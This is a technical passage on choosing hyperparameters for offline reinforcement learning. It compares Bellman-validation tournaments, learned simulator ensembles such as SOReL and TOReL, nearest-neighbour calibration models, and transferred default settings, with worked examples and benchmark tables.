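Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), which van der Laan and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts by asking what the ideal test function would be. Their answer is the candidate's own mistake, Qᵢ − Q^π, where Q^π is the true Q-function. Multiplying the errors by this function weights them most heavily where the candidate is most wrong. Nobody knows Q^π, but if some candidate Qⱼ is close to it, the difference hᵢⱼ = Qᵢ − Qⱼ is close to the ideal test. PBV therefore tries the differences from all the other candidates and keeps the worst result:

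score(Qᵢ) = maxⱼ { |average of hᵢⱼδᵢ| − ¼ |average of hᵢⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ)| }

The second term penalizes rivals that are far from the candidate being tested. Without it, when every candidate is at least slightly wrong, a wildly wrong rival could make the best candidate look bad. Suppose each episode has one step and the best candidate is 0.1 too high everywhere. A rival that is another 10 points higher would give it a score of 0.1 × 10 = 1 without the penalty. The penalty is 10²/4 = 25, so the score against that rival becomes −24. No rival of this kind can push the best candidate's score above 0.01, because the first term grows in proportion to the difference between the two, while the penalty grows with the square of that difference.

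PBV also compares every candidate with a function that is zero everywhere, but it can never select that function. In the three-state example, the true values score 0 and the half-size values score 0.09.

The guarantee for PBV does not require the true Q-function to be among the candidates, and it does not break down when two candidates are nearly identical. It does depend on a condition called *coercivity*. Let h be the difference between any candidate and the best one, and h′ the same difference at the next state and π's action there. For some constant κ above zero, the condition is

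|E[h(h − γh′)]| ≥ κE[h²]

This rules out mistakes that go undetected because they reappear one step later. A candidate that is too high by the same amount everywhere passes with κ = 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ is 0.99, and the error bound loosens as κ shrinks.

Coercivity holds automatically if π itself produced the log and the distribution of states is stable over time. But with γ at 0.99, the guarantee only limits the selected function's error to about 29 times the best candidate's, plus a term for limited data. With other logs, coercivity may fail, but it is certain to hold if γ²C < 1, where C is now the largest factor by which following π for one step from the logged data can raise the frequency of any state and action. With γ at 0.99, this requires C to be below 1.02, so π can barely differ from the behaviour policy. Van der Laan and colleagues describe this condition as stronger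 than necessary, so coercivity may hold on many logs that do not meet it.

An importance-weighted version, IW-PBV, removes the need for coercivity. It weights each transition by how often π would visit that state and take that action, relative to how often the pair appears in the log. Each weight is a single ratio, unlike the weights used with patient records, which multiply ratios over a whole treatment history. With correct weights, the averages describe the states that π visits, where the Bellman equation prevents errors from going undetected in this way.

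The weights have to be estimated, so the weight estimator also needs tuning. Van der Laan and colleagues choose among weight estimators with another tournament, which compares the logarithms of the ratios and needs no coercivity condition. The operator still has to choose some settings. In their experiments, the researchers discarded estimators with an effective sample size below 5% of the data, capped the weights at 50, and reduced the remaining differences by raising each weight to the power 1/T, usually with T = 5, which turns a weight of 32 into 2 before rescaling.

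### Fifteen versions of one robot

To test a tournament, researchers need candidates whose accuracy they know. Earlier studies generated them with FQE, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that FQE often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning and offered little control over the candidates' quality. They built candidates from altered simulators instead.

The experiments used two sets of 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Gravity varied in one set and the amount of random force in the other. In each test, one version served as the real environment and produced a log of 3,200 transitions. The candidates were the target policy's Q-functions in all 15 versions from that set, so the true Q-function was always among them.

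A tournament needs only two values from each candidate per transition, Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s′, π). The researchers obtained each value by resetting the altered simulator to the logged state and averaging 128 runs of the policy. This takes 819,200 simulated runs per candidate but no neural network training, and the saved values can be reused to test new selection methods.

The normalised LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method across ten target policies and three choices of real environment in each set. Other methods beat it in some cases but failed badly when a different environment was chosen as the real one. BVFT mostly gave the same results as squared temporal-difference error, probably because 3,200 transitions were too few to form useful groups. In a smaller test with five candidates, LSTD-Tournament also generally beat methods that could use the simulators directly, which surprised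 the researchers.

Selection was hardest when the candidate simulators differed by a moderate amount. Very similar simulators give similar values, so a wrong choice does little harm, and very different ones are easy to tell apart. The log's coverage mattered more than how much the candidates differed. When the log came from a policy trained separately under different gravity and noise, no method did well consistently, and LSTD-Tournament did worse than random choice in one environment.

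### The 2026 comparison

Van der Laan and colleagues reused these Hopper candidates and added a test closer to practice. They took target policies from DeepOPE, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, and logs from the D4RL collection. The test had 220 cases, which combined four simulated robots, five logs for each robot and 11 target policies. For each case, they trained 60 FQE candidates with different network designs, learning rates and training lengths.

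The table gives the average absolute error in the policy's value after each method chose a candidate using 3,200 transitions. The Hopper errors are in units of return, and the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst target policies for each robot.

| Method | Hopper, main set | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, five candidates | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
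| IW-PBV, T = 5 | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

On the main Hopper set, PBV's average error was about a quarter of that from squared temporal-difference error. It beat the original LSTD-Tournament by 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.15. With poor coverage, the interval for the same comparison included zero. Removing the penalty raised PBV's error to 2.15 on the main set but slightly improved the DeepOPE result.

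On DeepOPE the tournament methods nearly tied, and all of them did badly. An error of 0.6 means that the chosen estimate missed by 60% of the range of policy values. If the range were known, guessing its midpoint for every policy would never miss by more than 50%. Using 16 times as many transitions for selection barely changed the errors, so a shortage of validation data was not the main cause.

Coverage was probably the limiting factor. In a separate experiment with the same four robots, the researchers built each log by picking one of the 11 target policies at random for each episode, so about one episode in 11 came from the policy under evaluation. The average error fell to 0.091 for PBV and 0.088 for IW-PBV. The new logs also improved the data for training the FQE candidates, so the experiment does not show whether the error fell because the candidates were better or because the selection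 was. It does suggest that either improvement depends on a log that contains the target policy's behaviour. An operator could build this particular log only by running every target policy live.

Importance weighting had mixed results. In a similar Hopper experiment with good coverage, it lowered the average error from 16.61 to 12.85, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. On the original main set, it raised the error, even though it used extra data to fit the weights. More accurate weights did not consistently lead to more accurate policy values.

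### From value functions to a ranking of policies

Each of these tournaments chooses a value function for one given policy. The score measures how well a candidate function satisfies that policy's Bellman equation. An accurate Q-function has a score near zero even if the policy is terrible, so an operator cannot rank policies by comparing their tournament scores.

Zhang and Jiang tried two ways of ranking policies. The simpler one runs BVFT-PE separately for each policy and ranks the policies by the average value of their chosen Q-functions. The other enters every policy and Q-function in one tournament and subtracts λ times each function's average value from its loss, so a high estimated value improves a policy's rank. On the three simulated robots, both did about as well as the best FQE setting or better. The combined tournament did slightly better than the simpler method, but it needs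 a value for λ, which Zhang and Jiang tuned on Hopper.

The 2025 and 2026 studies report errors in estimated value, not regret or rank correlation, so they don't show how much a better-tuned evaluator improves the final choice of policy. Even a perfect tournament can only pick the best candidate estimate available for each policy. If the closest estimates are 58 for a policy worth 60 and 63 for a policy worth 50, the operator will still deploy the worse policy.

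Ranking also multiplies the computation required. PBV itself adds little, since 60 candidates require only 3,660 pairwise scores and no training. But fitting 60 FQE candidates for each of the 256 policies in one of Paine and colleagues' sweeps would take 15,360 FQE runs, compared with the 256 they used. An operator could reduce the number of runs by first discarding weak policies with an estimator that needs less computation, as Tang and Wiens did.

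## Using a learned model of the environment to choose hyperparameters

An operator without a simulator can try to learn one from the logged data, run every candidate policy in it and keep the policy with the highest simulated return. In Tang and Wiens's sepsis comparison, this method ranked policies less accurately than fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

Learned models have an advantage over value functions because an operator can check their predictions directly. The log contains the reward and next state that followed each action, so the operator can test the models on held-out data. Random variation in the outcomes adds the same amount to every model's squared error, so it does not change their ranking. The main drawback is that small errors can grow over an episode, because each simulated step starts from the model's previous prediction. A candidate policy may also lead the model into states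 where the operator cannot check its predictions against the log.

Fellows and colleagues (first posted May 2025, since revised) developed two methods that use learned models of the environment. SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) trains a policy inside the models and predicts its return in the real environment. TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) uses the models to choose hyperparameters for other offline algorithms.

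### An ensemble of learned simulators

Both methods train an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts normal distributions for the reward and the change in state. For the simulated robots, Fellows and colleagues trained ten networks and kept the eight with the lowest error on held-out transitions. The networks' predictions should be similar where the log has plenty of data and are more likely to differ where it has little, so their spread serves as a measure of uncertainty about the environment.

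The operator scores a policy by running it many times in networks drawn from the ensemble and taking the median return. Suppose a policy exploits a mistake in one of eight networks and earns 900 there, but earns 200 in each of the others. The mean is 287.5, while the median is 200. The median does not protect against a mistake that most of the networks share.

The quality of the ensemble itself has a separate score, the *posterior information loss* (PIL). It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the true outcomes of an action and a network's predicted outcomes. With normal distributions of fixed width σ, the PIL splits into two parts:

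PIL = prediction error + disagreement

The prediction error is the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the true average outcome, divided by 2σ². The disagreement is the average squared distance between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average, also divided by 2σ². Fellows and colleagues look for hyperparameters that make the sum of these two terms low and keep the terms roughly equal.

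An invented example with two networks and σ = 1 shows why the balance matters. The true average outcome is 10.

| Predictions | Prediction error | Disagreement | PIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 and 12.1 | 2 | 0.005 | 2.005 |
| 10 and 14 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both ensembles predict 12 on average. The first has the lower PIL, but its networks all predict nearly the same wrong value, so an operator would trust it too much. The second ensemble's spread matches its error. The balance condition rejects the first ensemble even though its total is lower.

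The operator also has to allow for noise in the environment when comparing the ensemble's disagreement with its prediction error. Held-out outcomes vary around their true average, which adds about 0.5 to the measured prediction error for every predicted variable, even if the ensemble is perfect. This variation doesn't increase disagreement, so a good ensemble could look overconfident. The problem did not appear in these experiments because the simulated robots move almost deterministically.

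### Tuning the model before the policy

SOReL chooses its hyperparameters in this order:

1. Choose the settings of the networks and of the ensemble, such as network size and the number of networks, to minimise the PIL while keeping its two parts roughly equal.
2. Freeze the ensemble and train a policy inside it under each setting of the policy learner.
3. Run each policy in the ensemble and keep the setting with the highest median return.

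The ensemble comes first because the third step relies on simulated returns, which would be unreliable if the ensemble were badly calibrated. SOReL's policies also remember earlier time steps, which lets them adapt to the real environment after deployment.

TOReL follows the same order as SOReL but replaces SOReL's learner with an existing offline algorithm. Fellows and colleagues applied it to four such algorithms. MOPO and MOReL train policies in learned models and penalise them for entering states where the models are uncertain. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and ReBRAC, which penalises both the policy and the critic for departing from logged actions, use no model of the environment. For these two, TOReL uses the ensemble only to compare settings. The researchers expect TOReL's simulated returns to rise and fall with real returns, but not to match them.

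SOReL scores each policy in the same ensemble that trained it. This carries the same risk as ranking policies by their training critics, since the policy may have learned to exploit the ensemble's errors. With IQL and ReBRAC, the ensemble is a more independent check, although it is trained on the same log as the critic and may share some of its errors.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Fellows and colleagues justify the PIL with a bound on regret, here the gap between the best possible policy and the policy that is optimal on average across the learned models:

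Regret ≤ 2R_max × the largest value of √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ))) over all policies

R_max is the largest possible regret. The bound shrinks to zero as the PIL does, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is useful only when the PIL is very small.

| PIL | Bound as a share of the maximum regret |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 159% |
| 0.001 | 62% |
| 0.0001 | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 6% |

The bound exceeds the maximum possible regret, and so guarantees nothing, when the PIL is above about 0.003. For normal distributions, the PIL equals the average squared error of the individual networks divided by 2σ². A PIL of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a typical error of 4.5% of σ, combined across the reward and every state variable. Reducing the bound to 6% of the maximum possible regret requires a typical error of about 0.45% of σ.

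A larger difficulty is that an operator cannot measure the PIL in the bound. That PIL averages over the states and actions a policy would meet in the real environment, and the bound takes the worst case over all policies. Fellows and colleagues instead estimate the PIL on a held-out tenth of the log, where the states and actions come from the behaviour policy. In the combination-lock environment used to prove that selection can be hard, an ensemble could predict almost every held-out transition correctly without having seen the only reward. Its measured PIL would be tiny, but its estimate of the best policy's value could still be wrong.

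The researchers reply that poor coverage should make the networks' predictions differ, which widens the range of simulated returns, and the operator can take that as a warning. This warning is useful but not guaranteed, because networks with the same design and the same data can err in the same direction when they extrapolate.

A second theorem gives the rate at which regret falls as the log grows. For a model with d parameters and N transitions, the bound is

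2R_max √(1 − exp(−Cd/((1 − γ)N)))

where C is an unknown constant. For large N, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the best rate possible under the theorem's assumptions. These include a model that can represent the true environment and data drawn from the same distribution of states and actions that the policy would produce, which is the condition that offline learning usually lacks. If C = 1 and γ = 0.99, bringing the bound down to 10% of the maximum takes 40,000 transitions per parameter. Fellows and colleagues note that many parameters may be redundant, which would reduce the requirement, and that rates of this kind cannot tell an operator whether a particular log is large enough. The theory supports the PIL as a sensible quantity to minimise, but the evidence that it helps choose policies has to come from experiments.

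### How well SOReL predicted returns

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on two simple control tasks and three simulated robots, with logs of increasing size and three training runs for each. They predicted every policy's return from the log, then ran the policy in the true environment to check the prediction.

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, SOReL's predictions missed the true return by 120 on average, compared with 470 for FQE. On Hopper, the average errors were 70 and 550. On small logs, SOReL tended to underestimate the return, which is safer than FQE's overestimates when an operator is deciding whether to deploy a policy. FQE cannot evaluate a policy that depends on earlier steps, so the researchers erased the policy's memory at every step. The comparison therefore used a simplified version of the policy that SOReL would normally deploy.

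The HalfCheetah error of 120 covers only the log sizes at which the two parts of the PIL were nearly equal. An operator could apply the same check, since it needs no live data, and it correctly flagged predictions from the smallest HalfCheetah logs as unreliable. But because the figure excludes the least trustworthy predictions, it does not show how accurate SOReL is on small logs. On Hopper, the ensemble passed the check at every log size, yet its simulated returns still varied widely. The true return fell within the predicted range, but such a wide range is little help in deciding whether to deploy.

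The logs were also favourable to SOReL, because the researchers collected the robot data themselves from agents that were learning online and made sure that each log included poor, medium and expert behaviour. They consider this breadth necessary unless the operator builds prior knowledge into the model. The experiments don't show that SOReL would succeed on NeoRL's narrow walker logs, where FQE failed. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed for narrow benchmark data can outperform SOReL on it, which is partly why they offer TOReL.

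The experiments tested only part of the tuning procedure. To save computation, the researchers fixed the network and ensemble settings instead of choosing them by PIL. They tuned the policy learner once for each task, at one log size, and reused the result at the others. In that sweep, the correlation between simulated and true returns was 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper, which is good evidence for the final step of the procedure. The first step, meant to spare the operator from tuning the evaluator with live trials, remains largely untested. The ensemble's design came from Jackson and colleagues' existing code, so SOReL may have inherited tuning from earlier work, as its developers suspect of FQE.

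### TOReL on four algorithms

To evaluate TOReL, Fellows and colleagues measured the correlation between simulated and true returns on 28 tuning tasks, each consisting of one algorithm and one dataset. The correlation was both strong (above 0.5, by their definition) and significant (p < 0.05) on 18 of the 28 tasks, but results differed greatly between algorithms.

| Algorithm | Tuning tasks | Settings in the full sweep | Tasks with a strong, significant positive correlation |
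|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 8 | 56 | 7 |
| MOReL | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| MOPO | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| IQL | 8 | 9 | 2 |

IQL accounts for six of the ten failures. The small sample partly explains these failures, since with only nine settings a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. But the six correlations ranged from 0 to 0.32, which is weak for any sample size. One of IQL's two successes is borderline, with a correlation of 0.65 and a p-value reported as 0.05.

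One of the other failures would mislead an operator. For MOReL on data from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the correlation was −0.53 and significant, so settings with higher simulated returns tended to produce worse policies. MOReL's correlations on its other five datasets were all at least 0.93, so an operator could not have predicted this failure from those results.

These are Pearson correlations, which compare values instead of ranks. A few disastrous settings can make such a correlation high even if the method cannot order the good ones. For example, if four policies have true returns of 5, 10, 90 and 100 and estimates of 0, 5, 100 and 80, the correlation is 0.97, but the operator would pick the second-best policy. The regret here is only 10 points, and avoiding the disastrous settings is valuable in itself, but a high Pearson correlation is weaker evidence of good selection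 than low regret.

Fellows and colleagues also tested four off-policy evaluation methods on ten of the tasks. These ten tasks used IQL and ReBRAC on five D4RL datasets, including two in which a simulated hand turns a pen or swings a hammer. TOReL had strong, significant correlations on six tasks, FQE on four, and importance sampling and doubly robust estimation on one each. DualDICE, which estimates how much more often a policy would visit each state than that state appears in the log, had none.

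TOReL's lead over FQE comes from only two tasks, the borderline IQL result and ReBRAC on Hopper, where TOReL's correlation was 0.98 and FQE's was 0.27. FQE had a slightly higher correlation on three of the four tasks where both methods succeeded. FQE also used published settings and was not tuned with any of the newer tests on held-out transitions, so the comparison does not show that a learned model beats a well-tuned FQE.

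On every dataset, the settings that TOReL selected earned true returns at least as high as those selected by any of the four methods. This result is more relevant to an operator than a correlation. But the researchers omitted error bars, citing the resources needed to repeat about 2,000 experiments. Without repeated runs, differences due to the choice of settings can't be separated from chance variation in training.

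Fellows and colleagues measured how much live data an online selection method would need to match TOReL's choice for ReBRAC. They used a bandit algorithm, which directs more trials to the policies that have done best so far. It needed 16,000 samples on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on the hammer task. On Walker2d, it did not match TOReL's choice within the budget.

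If a sample is one step of interaction, as seems likely from the numbers, 16,000 samples is just 16 full episodes of HalfCheetah. Saving 16 episodes matters little for a warehouse robot that can fail safely, but a lot when each episode is a patient's treatment or a week of plant operation. The saving also depends on using TOReL with an algorithm whose hyperparameter settings it can rank. Of the two model-free algorithms, TOReL ranked settings far better for ReBRAC.

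### Simulators made from logged transitions

In the earlier *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022) also fit a model to a log to choose hyperparameters, but for agents that keep learning after deployment. They call it a *calibration model*. To test a setting, they let an agent learn from scratch inside the model and measure its performance as it learns. They then give the chosen setting to a new agent, which learns in the real environment.

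Such a test may run for thousands of steps, long enough for a neural network's predictions to drift into impossible states. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues avoid this by building the simulator from the log. When the agent takes an action, the model finds the three most similar logged transitions, picks one at random, favoring the closest, and moves the agent to the state that followed, so every simulated state is one that really occurred. If the log contains nothing similar enough, the episode ends with the lowest return in the log.

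Straight-line distance can be a misleading measure of similarity between states, because two points on either side of a wall are close together but far apart for an agent that has to walk around it. The researchers therefore train a network to place states near each other if one soon follows the other in the log, and measure distance in that representation.

Tests of the method used Acrobot and Puddle World, a navigation task, with 30 logs of 5,000 transitions for each. The nearest-neighbour model yielded hyperparameters as good as those from a sweep in the real environment, while neural-network models often yielded poor ones. Policies trained offline on the same logs and then frozen generally did worse than an online learner with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Even 500 transitions were enough for the nearest-neighbour model, so a log too small to produce a good policy can still be large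 enough for choosing a learning rate. The drawback is that the agent learns in the real environment and makes its early mistakes there.

The theoretical guarantee is again much weaker than the experimental results. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues bound the loss in return from choosing hyperparameters in the model, and the bound grows with the square of the number of learning steps. The Acrobot runs lasted 15,000 steps. To guarantee a loss below 10% of the maximum return over that many steps, the errors in the model's transition probabilities would have to add up to less than about 0.000007 for each state and action. The researchers suggest that a better bound could use the fact that similar hyperparameters usually perform similarly.

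Whether the method worked on Cartpole depended on which situations the log covered. A near-optimal policy hardly ever drops the pole, so a model built from its log never simulated a fall, and nearly every hyperparameter setting looked excellent. A log from a random policy led to better choices, but they were still poor because the log had no examples of long balancing. Records from a well-run factory have the same problem as the near-optimal policy's log, since they contain few of the failures that a badly tuned agent would cause.

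Four years later, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, ran the first test on industrial records, using data from a water-treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. Their agent predicted future readings from three sensors, which measured membrane pressure and the temperature and cloudiness of incoming water, but it did not control anything. They used calibration models to choose the agent's learning rate.

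With a week of data, about 350,000 transitions, neural-network models tended to produce unrealistic readings after 50 to 100 steps. Nearest-neighbour models stayed more realistic over 30,000 steps and generally ranked the learning rates correctly. The most realistic simulation did not always give the best ranking. A learned distance measure produced the closest match to the real pressure readings, but plain distance between sensor readings ranked the learning rates better for the other two sensors, possibly because the learned measure had been tuned for pressure.

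The collapse of the neural networks shows that a network trained to predict one step ahead can be useless over a long simulation. SOReL's ensembles would not necessarily fail in the same way, since the plant models had no ensemble and had to simulate 142 noisy variables. In SOReL's tests on robots, however, the researchers programmed in the conditions that end an episode instead of having the networks learn them. This helped SOReL, and a plant operator might not be able to do the same.

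Changes in the plant were a bigger problem. Coblin and colleagues trained an agent on six months of records, built a nearest-neighbour model from another six months, and used the model to choose a learning rate for further training. On records from soon afterwards, very low learning rates worked well because little had changed. On records from three months later, the lowest rates did worse because the agent needed to adapt. Moderate rates scored best in the model in every case. Starting the simulations from states similar to those of the later period made little difference, even though this used data that an operator would not yet have.

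Prediction is also an easier test than control. The agent's predictions did not affect the plant, so Coblin and colleagues could replay later records to find the best learning rate. An operator could also tune a predictor on past records, without a model. A controller would change the pressures and chemical doses that follow, and the records don't contain the results of actions that weren't taken. No experiment at the plant has tested whether a learned model can choose hyperparameters for control.

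## Cautious defaults and settings carried over from other tasks

An operator who trusts none of these value estimates can fix every hyperparameter in advance and train a single policy. The outcome then depends on having a safe default, which can mean either a cautious setting that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy or a setting that produced good policies on other tasks. The two can conflict, because a setting that worked on a simulated robot may be too risky for hospital records. The most cautious choice there, copying the physicians, rules out any improvement on them.

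### How three algorithms stay close to the log

TD3+BC adds one term to an online algorithm called TD3. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximise the average, over logged states s and actions a, of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where λ = α / (average size of Q)

The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises distance from the logged action. Suppose actions are on a scale from −1 to 1, and an alternative's estimated value exceeds the logged action's by 10% of the average Q-value. With the default α of 2.5, the gain outweighs the penalty if the alternative is within 0.5 of the logged action, because 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.5². With α at 1, the limit is 0.32. A larger α here means less caution, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' general formula it means more.

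Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), applies the caution to the critic instead. It adds this penalty to the critic's training loss:

α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over all possible actions a′. If the critic gives the logged action a value of 5 and the only alternative a value of 8, the bracket is 3.05. Lowering the alternative's value to 5 reduces the bracket to 0.69. The bracket is also the standard loss for a classifier that predicts the logged action from the Q-values, so a very large α trains the critic to predict the behaviour policy's actions, regardless of their reward.

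Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses only logged actions to train its critic, so some caution is built in. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) gives it two further coefficients. The *expectile*, τ, sets how optimistic the value of a state, V(s), is about the logged actions. V(s) minimises squared errors, with weight τ on actions worth more than V(s) and 1 − τ on those worth less, and the critic then learns from r + γV(s′). If half the logged actions in a state are worth 10 and half are worth 0, V(s) is 5 with τ at 0.5, 7 at 0.7 and 9 at 0.9. If only one in ten is worth 10, the values are 1, 2.1 and 5, so V(s) reflects rare good actions well only when τ is high.

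The *inverse temperature*, β, controls how selectively the policy copies logged actions. Each action gets a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). If Q(s, a) is 0.3 higher than V(s), the weight is about 1.2 when β is 0.5, 2.5 when β is 3, and 20 when β is 10.

| Coefficient | Most cautious extreme | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, α | 0: copies the logged actions | Large: ordinary TD3 |
| CQL, α | Large: prefers logged actions regardless of reward | 0: no protection against overestimates |
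| IQL, τ | 0.5: learns the behaviour policy's value | Near 1: learns the value of the best logged actions |
| IQL, β | 0: copies all logged actions equally | Large: copies only the highest-rated actions |

### What caution prevents, and what it costs

Suppose a treatment has ten steps, and in every state the learned policy departs from the physicians' choices at most 1% of the time. Then at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of patients would get the same care the physicians would have given them, so the policy could raise or lower the survival rate by at most about 10 percentage points. Over 100 steps, the limit is about 63 points.

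None of the coefficients in the table enforces such a limit. They act only on logged states and don't directly control what the policy does in other states, so a cautious coefficient does not rule out a bad episode. Fujimoto and Gu found that returns varied widely from episode to episode for every offline algorithm they examined, including their own, while policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. Performance also varied between evaluations near the end of training, so results depended on when training stopped.

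Cautious settings lose little performance when the behaviour policy is good. On HalfCheetah, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, behaviour cloning scored 105.2 on an expert's log and TD3+BC scored 105.7. On a log of random actions, cloning scored 2.0, TD3+BC with the same α scored 10.2, and CQL scored 21.7. An operator can tell a good behaviour policy from a poor one without live trials, because the log contains the policy's returns.

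It is harder to recognize a log that contains the pieces of a good policy but no complete example. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the logs for the larger mazes contain few or no efficient routes. Kostrikov and colleagues report that cloning scored 0 on all four datasets for these mazes and TD3+BC scored at most 10.6. IQL, which could join the useful parts of different episodes, scored between 39.6 and 71.2 with τ at 0.9.

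Imitation can work in these mazes, however. Omi and colleagues tested ACT, which imitates short sequences of logged actions and ignores rewards, on newer AntMaze datasets. It outscored a tuned IQL by 0.88 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is the average return in the log. Some of the poor performance that seems to come from staying close to the logged actions may therefore come from imitating them one at a time.

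Cautious settings also make the other hyperparameters easier to choose, because policies that stay close to the behavior in the logged data are easier to rank from that data. Some algorithms let the operator adjust the level of caution after deployment, so it need not be fixed in advance.

### How sensitive results are to the coefficient

TD3+BC is fairly insensitive to the choice of α. Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between α = 2 and α = 3, although performance began to fall on some tasks at 1 and at 4. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the algorithm a de facto standard baseline and extends it into ReBRAC.

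IQL is more sensitive to its expectile, τ, and the better direction depends on the task. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high expectile reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%. In *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis*, Zhizhong Zhao and Ke Chen trained critics with five values of τ from 0.5 to 0.9. The rank correlation between τ and the resulting policy's return averaged 0.92 on AntMaze but −0.40 on one group of locomotion datasets, so neither a low, cautious τ nor a high, optimistic one is a reliable default for both.

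Omi and colleagues measured how strongly each hyperparameter correlated with performance, whether positively or negatively. In continuous control, ReBRAC's performance correlated most strongly with the policy's penalty for leaving the logged actions, and CQL's with a threshold that controls the conservative penalty. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest correlation for every algorithm. For CQL, it accounted for 56% of the total correlation in the median Atari game, compared with 12% for α.

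The effect of a coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards. TD3+BC divides by the average Q-value, so the same α has the same effect if every reward is ten times larger. IQL has no such correction, so with those larger rewards a β of 3 would act like a β of 30. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore divide locomotion rewards by the difference between the best and worst returns in the log. Anyone who copies a published β needs to copy its reward scaling too. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, leaving out reward normalisation reduced IQL's total return by 17.2%.

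### Defaults from 162,864 trained policies

The largest test of settings carried over from other tasks comes from the sweep by Omi and colleagues. It covered ten algorithms and 114 datasets, half from Atari games and the rest from simulated robots, hands and mazes.

A poor default can greatly reduce performance. In a comparison of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, performance varied more across hyperparameter settings than across random seeds in 92% of pairs, or 83% when outlying settings were excluded. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the choice of setting mattered about as much as the seed. A default therefore doesn't have to be the best setting for a task, as long as it is a good one.

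Their recipe for finding such a default is simple:

1. On each known task, keep the top 10% of trials by score.
2. Pool these trials across all the tasks.
3. For each numerical hyperparameter, take the median value in the pool. For a choice between categories, take the most common one.

For hyperparameters searched on a logarithmic scale, the median is taken over the logarithms, which puts the midpoint between 0.001 and 0.1 at 0.01 instead of about 0.05. This gives each algorithm one fixed setting.

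They tested the recipe on six algorithms and 25 environments, split into five groups of five. For each group, they recalculated the defaults without using its environments. They compared the results with those from the existing defaults in d3rlpy, a widely used software library. The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the scores. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below a score of 1, with higher scores counting as no shortfall.

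| Settings | Interquartile mean (higher is better) | Optimality gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on the target task | 0.93 | 0.27 |

On both measures, the transferred defaults achieved half the gain from full tuning without any live episodes on the target task. Full tuning took about 20,000 episodes per algorithm and task, and its score here is the average of the best quarter of the trials.

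A score of 0 is the return of a random policy, and 1 is the average return of the logged episodes. A typical policy trained with the transferred defaults scored 0.70, which is worse than the policy that produced its log. The averages include some algorithms that suited the tasks badly, so a well-chosen algorithm should do better. But a hospital or factory already has a behaviour policy that scores 1 by definition, so beating the library defaults is not enough reason to replace it.

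The pool may also have contained datasets closely related to the test tasks. Omi and colleagues often use "environment" to mean a single dataset, and they describe removing only the test environments. If one of the three Hopper datasets was in the test group, the other two could have influenced the default. 0.70 would then be an optimistic estimate for an entirely new task.

### Why half the gain is lost

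The recipe works because good values overlap between tasks. For each held-out task, the researchers estimated the region containing 80% of the values used in the best quarter of trials. The transferred values fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 33% to 63% for the library defaults and 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. Some library defaults were therefore worse than a random draw.

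Most algorithms were sensitive to only one to three hyperparameters in any given environment, and these often changed between environments. For ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on five datasets, including one kitchen task and two with a simulated humanoid, the most important hyperparameter was the number of actions the policy carries out before observing the state again. Default settings can therefore produce a poor policy even if only one value is far from the best, when the task is sensitive to that hyperparameter.

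Taking the median of each hyperparameter separately can also lose combinations that work well. Suppose half the known tasks need a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.001, and the other half need a learning rate of 0.00001 with a penalty of 0.1. On a log scale, the medians are 0.0001 and 0.01, which may suit none of the tasks when used together.

The recipe also gives every task in the pool about the same weight, so the default reflects the most common kinds of task. Of the 57 continuous-control datasets, 32 came from policies trained by reinforcement learning and only seven from people.

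### Choosing the algorithm as well

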